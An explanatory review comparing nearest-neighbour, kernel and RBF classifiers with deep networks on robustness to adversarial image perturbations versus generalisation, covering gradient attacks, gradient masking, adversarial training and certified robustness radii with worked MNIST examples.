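# Similarity-based classifiers and deep networks: robustness to adversarial inputs against generalisation

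## Two ways to classify, and what robustness means

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cat". Its designers fit it to training examples whose labels they already know, then apply it to new inputs. Similarity-based classifiers label an input according to how close it is to stored examples. Deep neural networks pass the input through many layers of arithmetic, and training determines the numbers used in every layer.

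Deep networks label complicated images far more accurately than similarity-based classifiers do, but an attacker can often make them mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Similarity-based classifiers seem to suffer less from this. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, found that kernel machines, a large class of similarity-based classifiers, lose accuracy more gradually under attack than conventionally trained neural networks do. However, they also cite an earlier experiment in which kernel machines were not robust. Researchers still disagree about whether a single classifier could be both accurate on complicated images and robust to attack.

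### Classifying by comparison with examples

Comparing images requires turning them into numbers. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, contains greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 numbers between 0 (no ink) and 1 (full ink). Each list is a point in a 784-dimensional space, so we can measure the distance between any two images.

The nearest-neighbour rule stores every training example, uses that distance to measure how far a new input lies from each, and copies the label of the closest. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, proved that with unlimited training data this rule errs at most twice as often as the best possible classifier. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, concluded that the nearest neighbour contains, in a sense, half the classification information in an infinite sample. But real training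 sets are finite, and a new image may lie far from every example in them.

A kernel machine takes account of many examples at once. For two classes its score is

f(x) = Σ αᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b

where x is the new input, the xᵢ are the training examples, and the kernel K(x, xᵢ) is a number for how similar the two are. Training finds the weights αᵢ, positive for examples that pull the score towards one class and negative for those that pull it towards the other, along with the constant b. The sign of f(x) gives the label. With more than two classes the machine computes one score per class and returns the class with the highest.

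The commonest choice of K is the Gaussian kernel, also called the RBF kernel (for "radial basis function", a function of distance from a point):

K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

The Gaussian kernel equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. The bandwidth σ, also called the length scale or width, sets how fast it falls. The similarity is 0.61 at a distance of σ, 0.14 at 2σ, and about 0.0003 at 4σ, which is negligible for most purposes. With a small bandwidth, only the closest examples count, and the classifier behaves much like the nearest-neighbour rule. With a large one, distant examples also contribute, so the score varies smoothly but may blur distinctions that matter. Much of what is reported about the robustness of Gaussian kernels depends on the bandwidth.

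*Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) explains that every valid kernel K corresponds to a mapping Φ from the inputs to a feature space, where K(x, x′) is the dot product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′). A kernel machine therefore draws a boundary that is flat in feature space but can be very curved in the original input space. It does not have to compute Φ, which matters for the Gaussian kernel because its feature space has infinitely many dimensions.

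Many flat boundaries may separate the same two classes. The support vector machine, or SVM, is a kernel machine that picks the one with the widest gap on either side. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) states this as an optimisation problem. With the classes labelled yᵢ = +1 and −1, the SVM finds the w and b with the smallest w·w that satisfy yᵢ(w·Φ(xᵢ) + b) ≥ 1 for every training example. The gap between the classes is 2/‖w‖, so minimising w·w maximises the gap. When no boundary separates the classes perfectly, a "soft margin" version allows some violations of the constraint but penalises them.

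Only the support vectors, the examples that constrain the boundary, get nonzero weights αᵢ. By Cortes and Vapnik's bound for separable data, the expected error on new inputs is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. They report ratios as low as 0.03 on real problems. The dimension of the feature space does not appear in the bound, which is why a machine with a billion-dimensional feature space can still label new digits well.

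An SVM widens the margin in feature space, but an attacker changes pixels, so a wide margin does not necessarily protect against tampering. How much of the margin carries over to pixel space depends on the kernel and, for an RBF-SVM (an SVM with a Gaussian kernel), on σ.

RBF networks use almost the same formula but were derived differently. In *Multivariable Functional Interpolation and Adaptive Networks*, Broomhead and Lowe (1988) proposed a network with one hidden layer in which each unit responds to the distance between the input and a centre, and each output is a weighted sum of these responses. While an ordinary neural unit divides the input space with a plane, a distance unit picks out a ball around its centre, so a single layer can cover a class that occupies several separate regions. Once the designer fixes the centres, finding the best output weights is a linear algebra problem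 with a guaranteed solution.

Broomhead and Lowe also saw such a network as interpolating between the known data points when given new inputs. This view makes sense near the data but is much less informative far from it.

An SVM with a Gaussian kernel computes the same kind of function as a radial basis function classifier. Its support vectors serve as the centres, so training chooses the centres as well as the weights. Schölkopf, Sung and colleagues (1997) compared the approaches on handwritten digits from the United States Postal Service in *Comparing support vector machines with Gaussian kernels to radial basis function classifiers*, and got the highest accuracy from the SVM.

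### What a deep network computes

A deep network is a chain of simple functions. The first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W₁, adds a vector of constants b₁ and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is h₁ = φ(W₁x + b₁). The second layer does the same to h₁, and so on. The last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of its inputs. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, the early layers slide small filters across the picture, so that each filter responds to a given pattern wherever it occurs.

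Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how badly the network's scores fit the correct labels, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss, which is how the loss would change with a small change to each weight. The training program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps over the training set many times.

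The last layer of a deep network draws flat boundaries in a feature space, just as an SVM does. Cortes and Vapnik describe the SVM's mapping into that space as "chosen a priori", whereas backpropagation adjusts all the layers that produce a network's features. In this process, called feature learning, the data determine which patterns in the input matter. Some newer kernel machines learn features too. As a result, two photographs of the same object from different angles can land close together in the learned space, even though they are far apart as lists of pixels. But ordinary training does not prevent two almost identical photographs from landing far apart.

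### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, and it is meaningful only together with a norm, a way of measuring the size of the change. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel.

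The two norms permit different attacks. With a common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker may shift every pixel of an MNIST digit by about 3% of the full range, a change whose ℓ2 length is at most 0.88. An ℓ2 budget of 0.88 would also permit that change, but it would let the attacker instead take a single pixel most of the way from white to black. A robustness figure therefore means little unless its norm and budget are reported with it.

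Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every change within the budget. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the budget always includes making no change. A classifier that labels every digit a 3 never changes its answer under attack, but it scores only about 10% on both measures because most of its answers are wrong.

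For most classifiers, experimenters cannot check every permitted change to an input, so they run the strongest attacks they have and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. This count is an upper estimate of robustness, because a better attack might cause the classifier to get some of those inputs wrong.

A gradient attack requires full access to the classifier, which the literature calls the white-box setting. It uses the machinery of training in reverse, holding the weights still and adjusting the input so that the loss goes up:

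1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel.
2. Move the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the total change now exceeds the budget, pull it back to the nearest permitted change.
4. Repeat until the label flips or the steps run out.

The quickest version, the "fast gradient sign method", takes a single step, adding ε or −ε to each pixel according to the sign of the gradient. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced it and attributes the weakness of networks to their nearly linear behaviour. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, the method made one deep network mislabel 89.4% of MNIST test digits. Attacks that take many steps are stronger, and Yadav and colleagues used one that also adapts its step size.

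In a query-only attack, or black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. One method nudges the input in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, and compares the two scores to infer which way the loss rises. This takes many queries. Another method builds an adversarial example against a substitute model and tries it on the target, which works surprisingly often.

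Query-only attacks matter even to an experimenter with full access, because they can reveal gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make a classifier look more robust than it is. This can happen with a Gaussian kernel. If σ is 0.5 and the nearest stored example is 10 units away, the similarity is e⁻²⁰⁰, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, along with its gradient. A gradient attack then has no direction to follow and stays where it started, even though a change within the budget may well flip the label. Testing small changes to the input would not help, because the similarity would still round to zero. An attacker could succeed instead by starting from an image of another class and moving towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong. If a weaker kind of attack succeeds where the gradient attack failed, the experimenter has good reason to suspect masking.

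The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which each round of training perturbs the inputs to be as hard as possible for the current model, then adjusts the weights to label them correctly. It looks for weights that minimise the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), where L is the loss, y is the correct label, and the maximum is over all changes δ within the budget. The early version in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* mixed clean inputs with single-step adversarial ones, and cut the error on single-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of a similar size barely helped, leaving the error between 86% and 91%, because random changes mostly cancel out while an attacker picks changes that add up. Adversarial training takes more computation because every step includes an attack.

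### Local consistency and generalisation

Robustness to small changes, or local consistency, means giving the same label to every input within a small distance of an example. Generalisation means labelling unseen inputs correctly, including inputs far from every training example. The two are easy to confuse because both sound like "getting similar things right".

A crude 7 on the MNIST grid can be drawn with a vertical stem of 20 black pixels and a bar of 6 running left from its top. The stem alone makes a 1. Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier stores both drawings. They differ in 6 pixels, so the ℓ2 distance between them is √6, or about 2.45. Any change to the 7 with an ℓ2 length below half of that, about 1.22, leaves the image closer to the stored 7 than to the stored 1, so no attack of that size can succeed.

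If the 7 moves sideways until it no longer overlaps its old position, a person still sees a 7. But 26 pixels have turned white and 26 others black, so the distance to the stored 7 is √52, about 7.2. The distance to the stored 1 is √46, about 6.8, so the rule labels the shifted 7 as a 1.

A convolutional network that had learned to detect a bar joined to a stem anywhere in the image would label the shifted 7 correctly, but it would have no guarantee like the one above. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.04 has an ℓ2 length of only 1.12, and ordinary training does not check whether such a change can flip the label.

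### How the question arose

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) brought the problem to wide attention in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network return a chosen wrong label, and found one for nearly every image they tried. The changes were invisible on photographs. Other networks often misclassified the altered images too, including networks with a different design or different training data.

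They contrasted this with an assumption behind many kernel methods, that inputs close enough to a training example belong to its class and that the classifier will treat them that way. They concluded that this assumption fails for deep networks. Random noise does not reveal the failure. A network still classified about half of MNIST digits correctly under noise that made them hardly readable, while much smaller adversarial changes made it misclassify them every time.

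Part of their explanation was that deep networks generalise non-locally, meaning they can assign a confident label in regions with no training examples nearby, for instance to a known object seen from a new viewpoint. They also bounded each layer's Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Multiplying these bounds gives a bound for the whole network. They found a large product, which allows adversarial examples but does not show that they exist, whereas a small one would have ruled them out within some distance.

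Their experiments covered neural networks and simple linear classifiers. The linear classifiers were also vulnerable, so depth alone cannot explain the vulnerability. They based the contrast with kernel methods on the assumptions those methods make, and others later compared them directly under attack.

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) asked whether a deep network could be designed to generalise in its abstract feature space and also keep "local generalization in the input space", which corresponds to local consistency. They noted that putting an SVM on top of the network's learned features would not achieve this, because the SVM's local consistency would apply to the features and not to the pixels.

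Gu and Rigazio trained a second network to clean adversarial changes out of MNIST digits, and for one small classifier this cut the error on existing adversarial examples from 99.9% to 2.3%. But when they attacked the cleaner and the classifier together as one system, the average distortion needed to fool it was only 0.049, compared with 0.084 for the classifier alone. They then added a training penalty on how strongly each layer responds to changes in its input. This raised the average distortion needed to fool the same classifier from 0.084 to 0.107, but the error on clean digits also rose, from 1.8% to 2.3%, and the attacks still succeeded every time. Gu and Rigazio concluded that the vulnerability came more from the training procedure and its objective than from the architecture. Two small experiments on easy digits are weak evidence for such a general claim, and other researchers have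 proposed different causes.

Some researchers attribute the robustness of similarity-based classifiers to comparison itself. A score built from distances to stored examples changes gradually and falls off far from them, so a small perturbation has little effect. Others reply that relying on nearby examples also stops these classifiers from handling complex tasks, where most new inputs resemble no stored example. A third view is that the conflict between robustness and generalisation comes from the data, because the patterns that best predict the label may be ones that an attacker can easily reverse. Other researchers hold that the classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, but that current training methods fail to find one.

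## The case that comparing inputs with examples gives robustness

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made an early version of this case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the 2014 paper that introduced the fast gradient sign method. They argued that deep networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear functions, and that units that respond to distance do not have this problem.

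### How small changes add up in a linear score

A linear score, w·x + b, multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε raises the score most by adding ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every pixel with a negative one. Each change raises the score by ε times the absolute value of that pixel's weight. With n pixels and weights of mean absolute value m, the score rises by εmn.

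Suppose a classifier scores a 784-pixel MNIST digit using weights that all have size 0.1. Changing each pixel by ε = 0.05 in the direction that lowers the score shifts it by only 0.005 per pixel, but by 3.9 in total. This flips the label if the score was 3 points above a threshold of zero. If the sign of each change is random instead, the score typically shifts by only about εm√n = 0.14, where m is the weight size and n is the number of pixels.

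The limit on each pixel doesn't depend on the number of pixels, n, but the total shift grows with n. Goodfellow and colleagues found this troubling because digital images often store each pixel with 8 bits, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the full range. A classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that, but a linear classifier with enough inputs will.

The argument also extends to deep networks. Designers choose units that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train, and even units with curved activation functions usually operate where the curve is nearly straight. An attack derived for a linear model should therefore also work on a deep network. The fast gradient sign method is such an attack, since it treats the loss as a linear function around the input.

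The experiments fit this prediction. For a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s, the method finds the worst possible change, and at ε = 0.25 it raised the error from 1.6% to 99%. On a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a step of 0.1 on preprocessed images produced an error of 87%. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit steadily along the attack direction, the network's scores changed almost linearly and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of step sizes, which would not happen if the function were erratic and its errors lay in tiny pockets.

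They also tested two rival explanations on MNIST at ε = 0.25. If the errors came from quirks of individual networks, averaging several networks should remove them, but an average of twelve still mislabelled 91.1% of the adversarial digits. If the errors arose because classifiers never learn what real digits look like, a model trained to represent the digits themselves should be robust, but the one they tested mislabelled 97.5%.

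Deep networks can still be robust, because a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any function, including one that stays constant around every training example, which no linear classifier can do while still telling the examples apart. Ordinary training doesn't require networks to learn such a function. *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) used the linear explanation to guide its design and built networks from highly non-linear units.

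### How far an attack can move an input from a template

A template classifier stores one or more typical examples per class and picks the class of the nearest one. If each of an image's n pixels changes by ε, the whole change has ℓ2 length ε√n. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the input to any template changes by at most this much, which is 28ε for a 28×28 MNIST digit. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of pixels. This doubles the possible change in distance, but quadruples the possible shift in a linear score if the mean weight stays the same.

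Suppose a digit lies at distance 6 from the template of its own class and 10 from the nearest template of another class. If an attacker moves the digit by a distance t, it will be at most 6 + t from its own template and at least 10 − t from any other class's template. The label therefore cannot change as long as 6 + t is less than 10 − t, which is true for any t below (10 − 6)/2 = 2.

- At ε = 0.05 the digit can move at most 1.4, so the label holds.
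- At ε = 0.1 it can move 2.8 and the guarantee lapses. The label may still hold, but the two distances alone no longer ensure it.

The same formula covers the nearest-neighbour rule. The guaranteed radius is half the difference between the input's distance to the nearest stored example of any other class and its distance to the nearest example overall. The guarantee holds against every possible attack within that radius, and computing it takes no gradients.

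### Whether the comparison does the protecting

The contrast between εmn and ε√n is weaker than it looks, because εmn is a change in a score and ε√n is a change in a distance. Multiplying b and all the weights by ten makes the linear score shift ten times as far under attack without changing any label. The two quantities become comparable if we rescale b and the weights so that the weight vector w has length 1. The size of the score is then the ℓ2 distance from the input to the boundary. The mean weight size m is now at most 1/√n, so the largest possible shift, εmn, is at most ε√n, which is the same bound as for the template.

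Two Gaussian units make the point more directly. Let one unit sit at a template a for the first class and the other at a template b for the second, with equal heights and bandwidths. The classifier picks the class whose unit responds more strongly. Since the response falls with distance, the first class wins when

‖x − a‖² < ‖x − b‖²

Expanding both sides gives a term ‖x‖² on each, which cancels, and what remains is

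2(b − a)·x < ‖b‖² − ‖a‖²

This condition is linear in x, so the boundary is flat, and it lies halfway between the templates. A linear classifier with weights a − b and the right constant gives each input the same label as the template classifier does. The two classifiers therefore have identical robust accuracy under every perturbation budget and every norm, even though one compares inputs with examples and the other adds up weighted pixels.

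The label's robustness depends on the distance from the input to the boundary. In the example with distances 6 and 10, that distance is (10² − 6²)/2D = 32/D, where D is the distance between the two templates. If the templates are 16 apart, the input lies on the line between them and the boundary is 2 away, exactly the guaranteed radius. If they are only 8 apart, the boundary is 4 away and a move of 2.8 cannot reach it. Whether the attacker can move the input the full 2.8 towards the boundary also depends on how the templates' pixels differ. If the templates are 16 apart because they differ completely in 256 pixels and agree in the rest, a limit of 0.1 per pixel lets the attacker move the input only 1.6 towards the farther template, which is short of the boundary, so the label does not change.

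The Gaussian does change the confidence. With templates 16 apart and σ = 3, the correct unit responds with 0.135 before the attack and the rival with 0.004. After the attacker moves the input the full 2.8 towards the rival, the rival has the larger response, but it is only 0.056 because the input is still 7.2 away from the rival template. By contrast, a linear score for the wrong class keeps growing as the input moves further past the decision boundary, however far it gets from any real digit.

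An attack can also leave the classifier with high confidence. If the attack's budget is large enough to reach a rival template, the Gaussian unit there gives its maximum response of 1. Confidence is low when the attack ends far from all the templates, which is common for small budgets but not certain.

Comparison can still help when each class has many templates, because the boundary can then curve around the data. In some problems, a curved boundary stays further from both classes than any flat one could. For example, if one class forms a small ring inside a larger ring formed by the other, no flat boundary can separate them.

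### A guarantee for kernel machines

A kernel machine with a Gaussian kernel adds up many such units with different weights, so the distances to two templates no longer settle the label. It is still possible to work out how fast its score can change. As in the previous section, Φ maps inputs to the feature space, where the score is a dot product with a vector w plus a constant b. Write ‖f‖ for the length of w. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, give the formula for this norm:

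‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here the αᵢ are the weights on the training examples. A bound on the change in score follows in three steps.

1. For two inputs x and x′, the constant b cancels, and the difference in score is w·(Φ(x) − Φ(x′)). It cannot exceed ‖f‖ times the distance between Φ(x) and Φ(x′).
2. The squared distance between Φ(x) and Φ(x′) is K(x, x) + K(x′, x′) − 2K(x, x′). For the Gaussian kernel this equals 2 − 2exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the ordinary distance between x and x′.
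3. Since 1 − e⁻ᵗ is never more than t for positive t, that quantity is at most d²/σ². So the distance in feature space is at most d/σ.

Together these give

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖d/σ

The score's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most ‖f‖/σ. The label cannot change until the score reaches zero, so it holds for every change with an ℓ2 length below

σ|f(x)|/‖f‖

For an SVM, the margin in feature space guarantees a margin in pixel space. Every training example that meets the margin constraint has a score with an absolute value of at least 1, so its predicted label stays the same for any change in pixel space smaller than σ/‖f‖. This distance is half the gap between the classes in feature space, multiplied by the bandwidth σ. New inputs may have scores closer to zero, which shrinks the guaranteed distance in proportion.

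A wider kernel increases the bandwidth σ in the numerator, but it usually also needs a larger norm to fit the same data. If two training examples of opposite classes lie at distance d, and the scores must be at least 1 at one and at most −1 at the other, the score has to change by at least 2 over that distance. The bound above then requires ‖f‖ to be at least 2σ/d, so the guaranteed radius at those examples is at most d/2, whatever the bandwidth. In a problem with only these two examples and b = 0, increasing σ from d to 10d raises the smallest possible norm from about 2.25 to about 20, and the guaranteed radius rises only from 0.44d to 0.50d. The norm is large at σ = 10d because the two units are almost identical, so separating the examples takes weights of about 200 with opposite signs.

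The norm also grows when hard data scatter each class over many separate clusters. If each of two classes forms one tight cluster and the clusters lie many bandwidths apart, one Gaussian bump per class is enough. The norm is then about √2, and the guaranteed radius at the examples is about 0.7σ. If the data form M clusters, all many bandwidths apart, each needs its own bump and the norm is about √M. With 10,000 clusters, the norm is about 100 and the guaranteed radius is only about 0.01σ. Complex tasks tend to have both problems, with some examples of different classes close together and others of the same class far apart.

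For the 10,000 clusters, however, the guarantee is far too pessimistic. A single bump of height 1 never slopes more steeply than about 0.61/σ, and bumps many bandwidths away from x have almost no effect on the score there, but the norm still includes them. A better guarantee has to depend on how the classifier behaves near x.

### Guarantees around a single input

Hein and Andriushchenko derived such a local guarantee for any classifier whose scores change smoothly. Let c be the class with the highest score at x, and let j be a rival. The lead of c over j is f_c(x) − f_j(x). If an attacker moves the input, the lead can shrink by at most the length of the move times the steepest slope along the way. Consider a ball of radius R around x and let L be the steepest slope of the lead anywhere in the ball. The label then holds against j for moves shorter than

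min(R, (f_c(x) − f_j(x))/L)

The move must be shorter than R because the bound on the slope applies only inside the ball. A larger ball allows longer moves but may include steeper regions, so the method searches for the R that gives the best result. It then takes the smallest radius over all rivals.

A linear classifier has the same slope everywhere, so the guarantee is exact. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the slope is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, mn, so the local guarantee gives the same εmn as the linear explanation.

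For kernel machines with a Gaussian kernel, Hein and Andriushchenko wrote the squared slope as a sum over all pairs of training examples and bounded each term separately over the ball. The guarantee is valid but loose, because the terms cannot all reach their worst values at the same point. On MNIST, a Gaussian kernel classifier with the usual penalty on ‖f‖ had a clean error of 1.48% and an average guaranteed ℓ2 radius of 0.058. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, that is a change of 0.002 per pixel, less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image. The changes their attack used to flip the label averaged 1.91. The average smallest change that flips the label is therefore between 0.058 and 1.91, too wide a range to show how robust the classifier was.

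They then replaced the usual penalty on the norm with a penalty on the slopes of the differences between class scores at the training examples. The clean error barely changed, at 1.44%, but the attack now needed an average change of 3.12, compared with 2.39 without any penalty and less than that with the norm penalty. A small norm therefore does not necessarily make a classifier harder to attack, perhaps because the norm penalty also lowers the scores.

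These results suggest that a Gaussian kernel is not protective in itself. On one test digit, a 1, the attack needed a change of length 1.2 to fool either the standard kernel classifier or a network with one hidden layer and ordinary weight decay (a penalty on large weights). With the slope penalty, the required length rose to 3.5 for the kernel classifier and 2.6 for the network. One digit is weak evidence, but the slope penalty also helped a much deeper network on CIFAR-10. There the attack needed changes two to three times as large as with weight decay or dropout (another standard way to limit overfitting), though clean accuracy was slightly lower. Flattening the score around the training data seems to matter more for robustness than computing distances.

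### The 2014 experiments on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues tested distance units in a small experiment that proponents of RBF networks still cite. They attacked three classifiers on MNIST with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25. The first was a shallow RBF network, which has one Gaussian-like unit per class and no hidden layers. The second was a maxout network, a deep network whose units each return the largest of several linear functions. The third was softmax regression, a linear classifier that converts its scores into probabilities.

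| Classifier | Error on adversarial digits | Mean confidence in its mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The RBF network's mean confidence was 60.6% on clean digits and fell to 1.2% when the attack succeeded. The winning class can have a confidence of only 1.2% because each unit gives its own probability and the ten values need not add up to 100%. Because of this low confidence, Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples.

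This is an unusual meaning of "immune", because the RBF network still mislabelled 55.4% of the altered digits. Its robust accuracy was therefore at most 44.6%, which is much better than the maxout network's 10.6% but poor for handwritten digits. The network's low confidence in its errors is a warning that something is wrong with the input, but it does not supply the correct label. The warning becomes useful if a system can decline to answer. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) used it this way, with a confidence threshold for rejecting inputs.

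Even the 44.6% is an upper estimate, because the attack took a single step. Researchers have since attacked RBF-SVMs with much stronger methods. The attack budget is also large, since an ε of 0.25 lets the attacker move a digit by up to 7 in ℓ2 distance, well beyond the guaranteed radius of 2 in the template example. The theory of distances does not predict that labels will survive a change this large, and most of them changed.

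The RBF network's advantage is clearer on pure noise. Goodfellow and colleagues generated 10,000 images by drawing every pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and counted a mistake whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The maxout network made this mistake on 98.35% of the images, with a mean confidence of 92.8%. Softmax regression made it on 59.8% of them, and the RBF network on none.

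The difference comes from how far the noise lies from the templates. Each of the 784 pixels adds at least 1 to the expected squared distance, so noise of this kind lies about 28 or more from any fixed template. A Gaussian unit with a moderate bandwidth hardly responds at that distance, whereas a linear score can be large anywhere. But a deep network can also learn to reject noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to make no mistakes on these noise images without losing accuracy on clean images, although a single gradient step applied to the noise still fooled it.

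They also measured how well adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. They made adversarial digits using a deep maxout network, then tested the other two classifiers on the digits it misclassified. Softmax regression chose the same wrong label as the maxout network for 54.6% of these digits, and the RBF network did so for 16.0%.

Much of that gap arises because the RBF network made fewer mistakes on these digits. Among the digits that both classifiers got wrong, softmax regression agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%. Since the RBF network's overall agreement was 16.0%, it mislabelled about 29% (16.0/54.3) of the digits that fooled the maxout network. Attacks aimed at the RBF network itself produced an error rate nearly twice as high, so testing it only with adversarial examples generated for another model would have greatly overstated its robustness.

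The agreement on wrong labels is still well above the 11% that random guessing among the nine wrong digits would give. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that the RBF network itself has a strong linear component. The two-unit calculation also suggests this, because a network with one equally wide unit per class draws flat boundaries between classes.

They then tried to combine the two approaches in deep RBF networks and other models with distance-like units. Every version that resisted adversarial changes also fitted the training set badly when trained by gradient descent. They suggested that better training methods might one day remove this conflict between ease of training and adversarial robustness.

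### Nearest neighbours and the shape of the data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, gave a different reason to expect robustness from comparison. They started from the observation that real images fill very little of pixel space. If a camera photographs a rigid object turning under a dimming lamp, two numbers, the object's angle and the lamp's brightness, describe every picture, so the pictures form a two-dimensional surface in a space with one dimension per pixel. The codimension is the number of dimensions left over, which would be 782 for a 784-pixel image. An attacker can push a picture off the surface in each of those directions, to places where the training set has no examples.

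A simplified case shows why this may hurt networks more than nearest neighbours. Suppose the two classes lie on flat parallel sheets and many coordinates are zero in every example. If an attacker adds h to one of these unused coordinates, the squared distance to every stored example grows by h², so the nearest neighbour stays the same. A network, however, has weights on the unused coordinates. In training, the gradient for each of these weights is proportional to the coordinate's value, which is always zero, so without weight decay the weights keep their random starting values. An attacker can then exploit all of them at once by changing the unused coordinates.

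Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also proved a guarantee for curved surfaces. Let ρ be the shortest distance from the data surfaces to the boundary halfway between the classes, so that different classes are at least 2ρ apart. Suppose every point on a class's surface lies within δ of a training example of that class. The attacker picks any point on the surface and moves it by up to ε.

- The altered input lies at most ε + δ from a stored example of its own class.
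- It lies at least 2ρ − ε from every example of another class.

The nearest-neighbour rule is therefore correct if ε + δ is less than 2ρ − ε, that is, if δ is less than 2(ρ − ε). Unlike the guaranteed radius for a single digit, this result covers every possible image on the surfaces.

They compared this with a simple model of adversarial training, a learner that is certain to be correct only within a distance ρ of each training example. This learner needs δ to be at most ρ − ε, so its training set must be twice as fine. For two flat sheets of k dimensions, they showed that it needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as the nearest-neighbour rule, which is about 1,000 times as many when k = 20.

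The comparison depends on how well that model describes real networks. An adversarially trained network may well behave sensibly beyond the balls around its training examples, in which case its disadvantage is smaller than the theorem implies. In the experiments on the flat sheets, though, attacks within the training budget still succeeded against adversarially trained networks, and did so more easily as the codimension grew. The nearest-neighbour rule made no mistakes with 450 examples. The network improved when given 6,498 examples but still did worse than the nearest-neighbour rule.

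The guarantee also requires many examples and clear-cut labels. The number of examples needed to cover a surface grows exponentially with its dimension k, but not with the number of pixels. For the 7 that slid sideways in the previous section, the training set would have to contain 7s in nearly every position. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite earlier work showing that a vote among a small, fixed number of neighbours is not robust where even the best possible classifier would be unsure of the labels.

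Their MNIST test is easy to misread because they built the adversarial digits against different classifiers. They attacked two convolutional networks with a many-step gradient method under an ℓ∞ constraint, and attacked nearest neighbours with a separate method that moves a digit away from stored examples of its own class and towards those of other classes.

| Attack built against | Result |
|---|---|
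| Conventionally trained network | Nearest neighbours did much better than the network |
| Adversarially trained network (trained at ε = 0.3) | Nearest neighbours did about as well as the network up to ε = 0.3; at ε = 0.5 they scored 78% and the network 0% |
| Nearest neighbours | The attack fooled nearest neighbours but not the adversarially trained network |

In the first two tests, the nearest-neighbour rule was tested only on examples designed to fool other models, so its scores measure resistance to transferred attacks, not robust accuracy. The 78% cannot be robust accuracy, because with ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn any MNIST digit into the same uniform mid-grey image, since no pixel is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. A classifier can give that image only one label, so its robust accuracy at this ε cannot exceed the share of the most common digit, about 11%.

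When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked nearest neighbours directly, the adversarially trained network scored higher. They pointed out that many of the digits that nearest neighbours misclassified had begun to look like the new class. Most people would take one altered 0 for an 8, but the network still classified it as a 0 with a confidence of 0.91. For that digit, nearest neighbours arguably gave the better answer. Robust accuracy, the standard measure, would still count that answer as an error because it assumes that no change within the budget alters the true label.

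## The case that comparison with examples fails on complex tasks

The guarantees for nearest neighbours and kernel machines cover only inputs near a stored example or well inside a class. In *The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines*, Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005) argued that complex tasks contain too many inputs that are neither. Their argument concerns local kernels, whose value approaches a constant (zero for the Gaussian) as two inputs move apart. A machine with a local kernel learns about its target only near its examples, so it needs more examples the more often the target changes, even when a short rule describes all the changes.

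### How the number of examples grows with dimension

The simplest local methods predict by averaging the labels of nearby examples. For many of them the expected error, apart from noise in the labels, is

C₁/(nσᵈ) + C₂σ⁴

where n is the number of examples, d is the dimension of the data, σ is the bandwidth, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term is large when too few examples fall within a bandwidth of the input. The second is large when the average takes in examples so distant that their labels differ. With the best choice of σ, the error falls in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)).

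A task that needs n₁ examples in one dimension then needs roughly n₁^((4+d)/5) in d dimensions. If 100 examples are enough in one dimension, ten dimensions require about 400,000 and twenty require about 4 billion. This growth, which statisticians call the curse of dimensionality, arises because neighbourhoods in many dimensions are mostly empty. If data fill a cube evenly, a smaller cube that holds 1% of them has sides 63% as long as the full cube's in ten dimensions, and more than 95% as long in a hundred.

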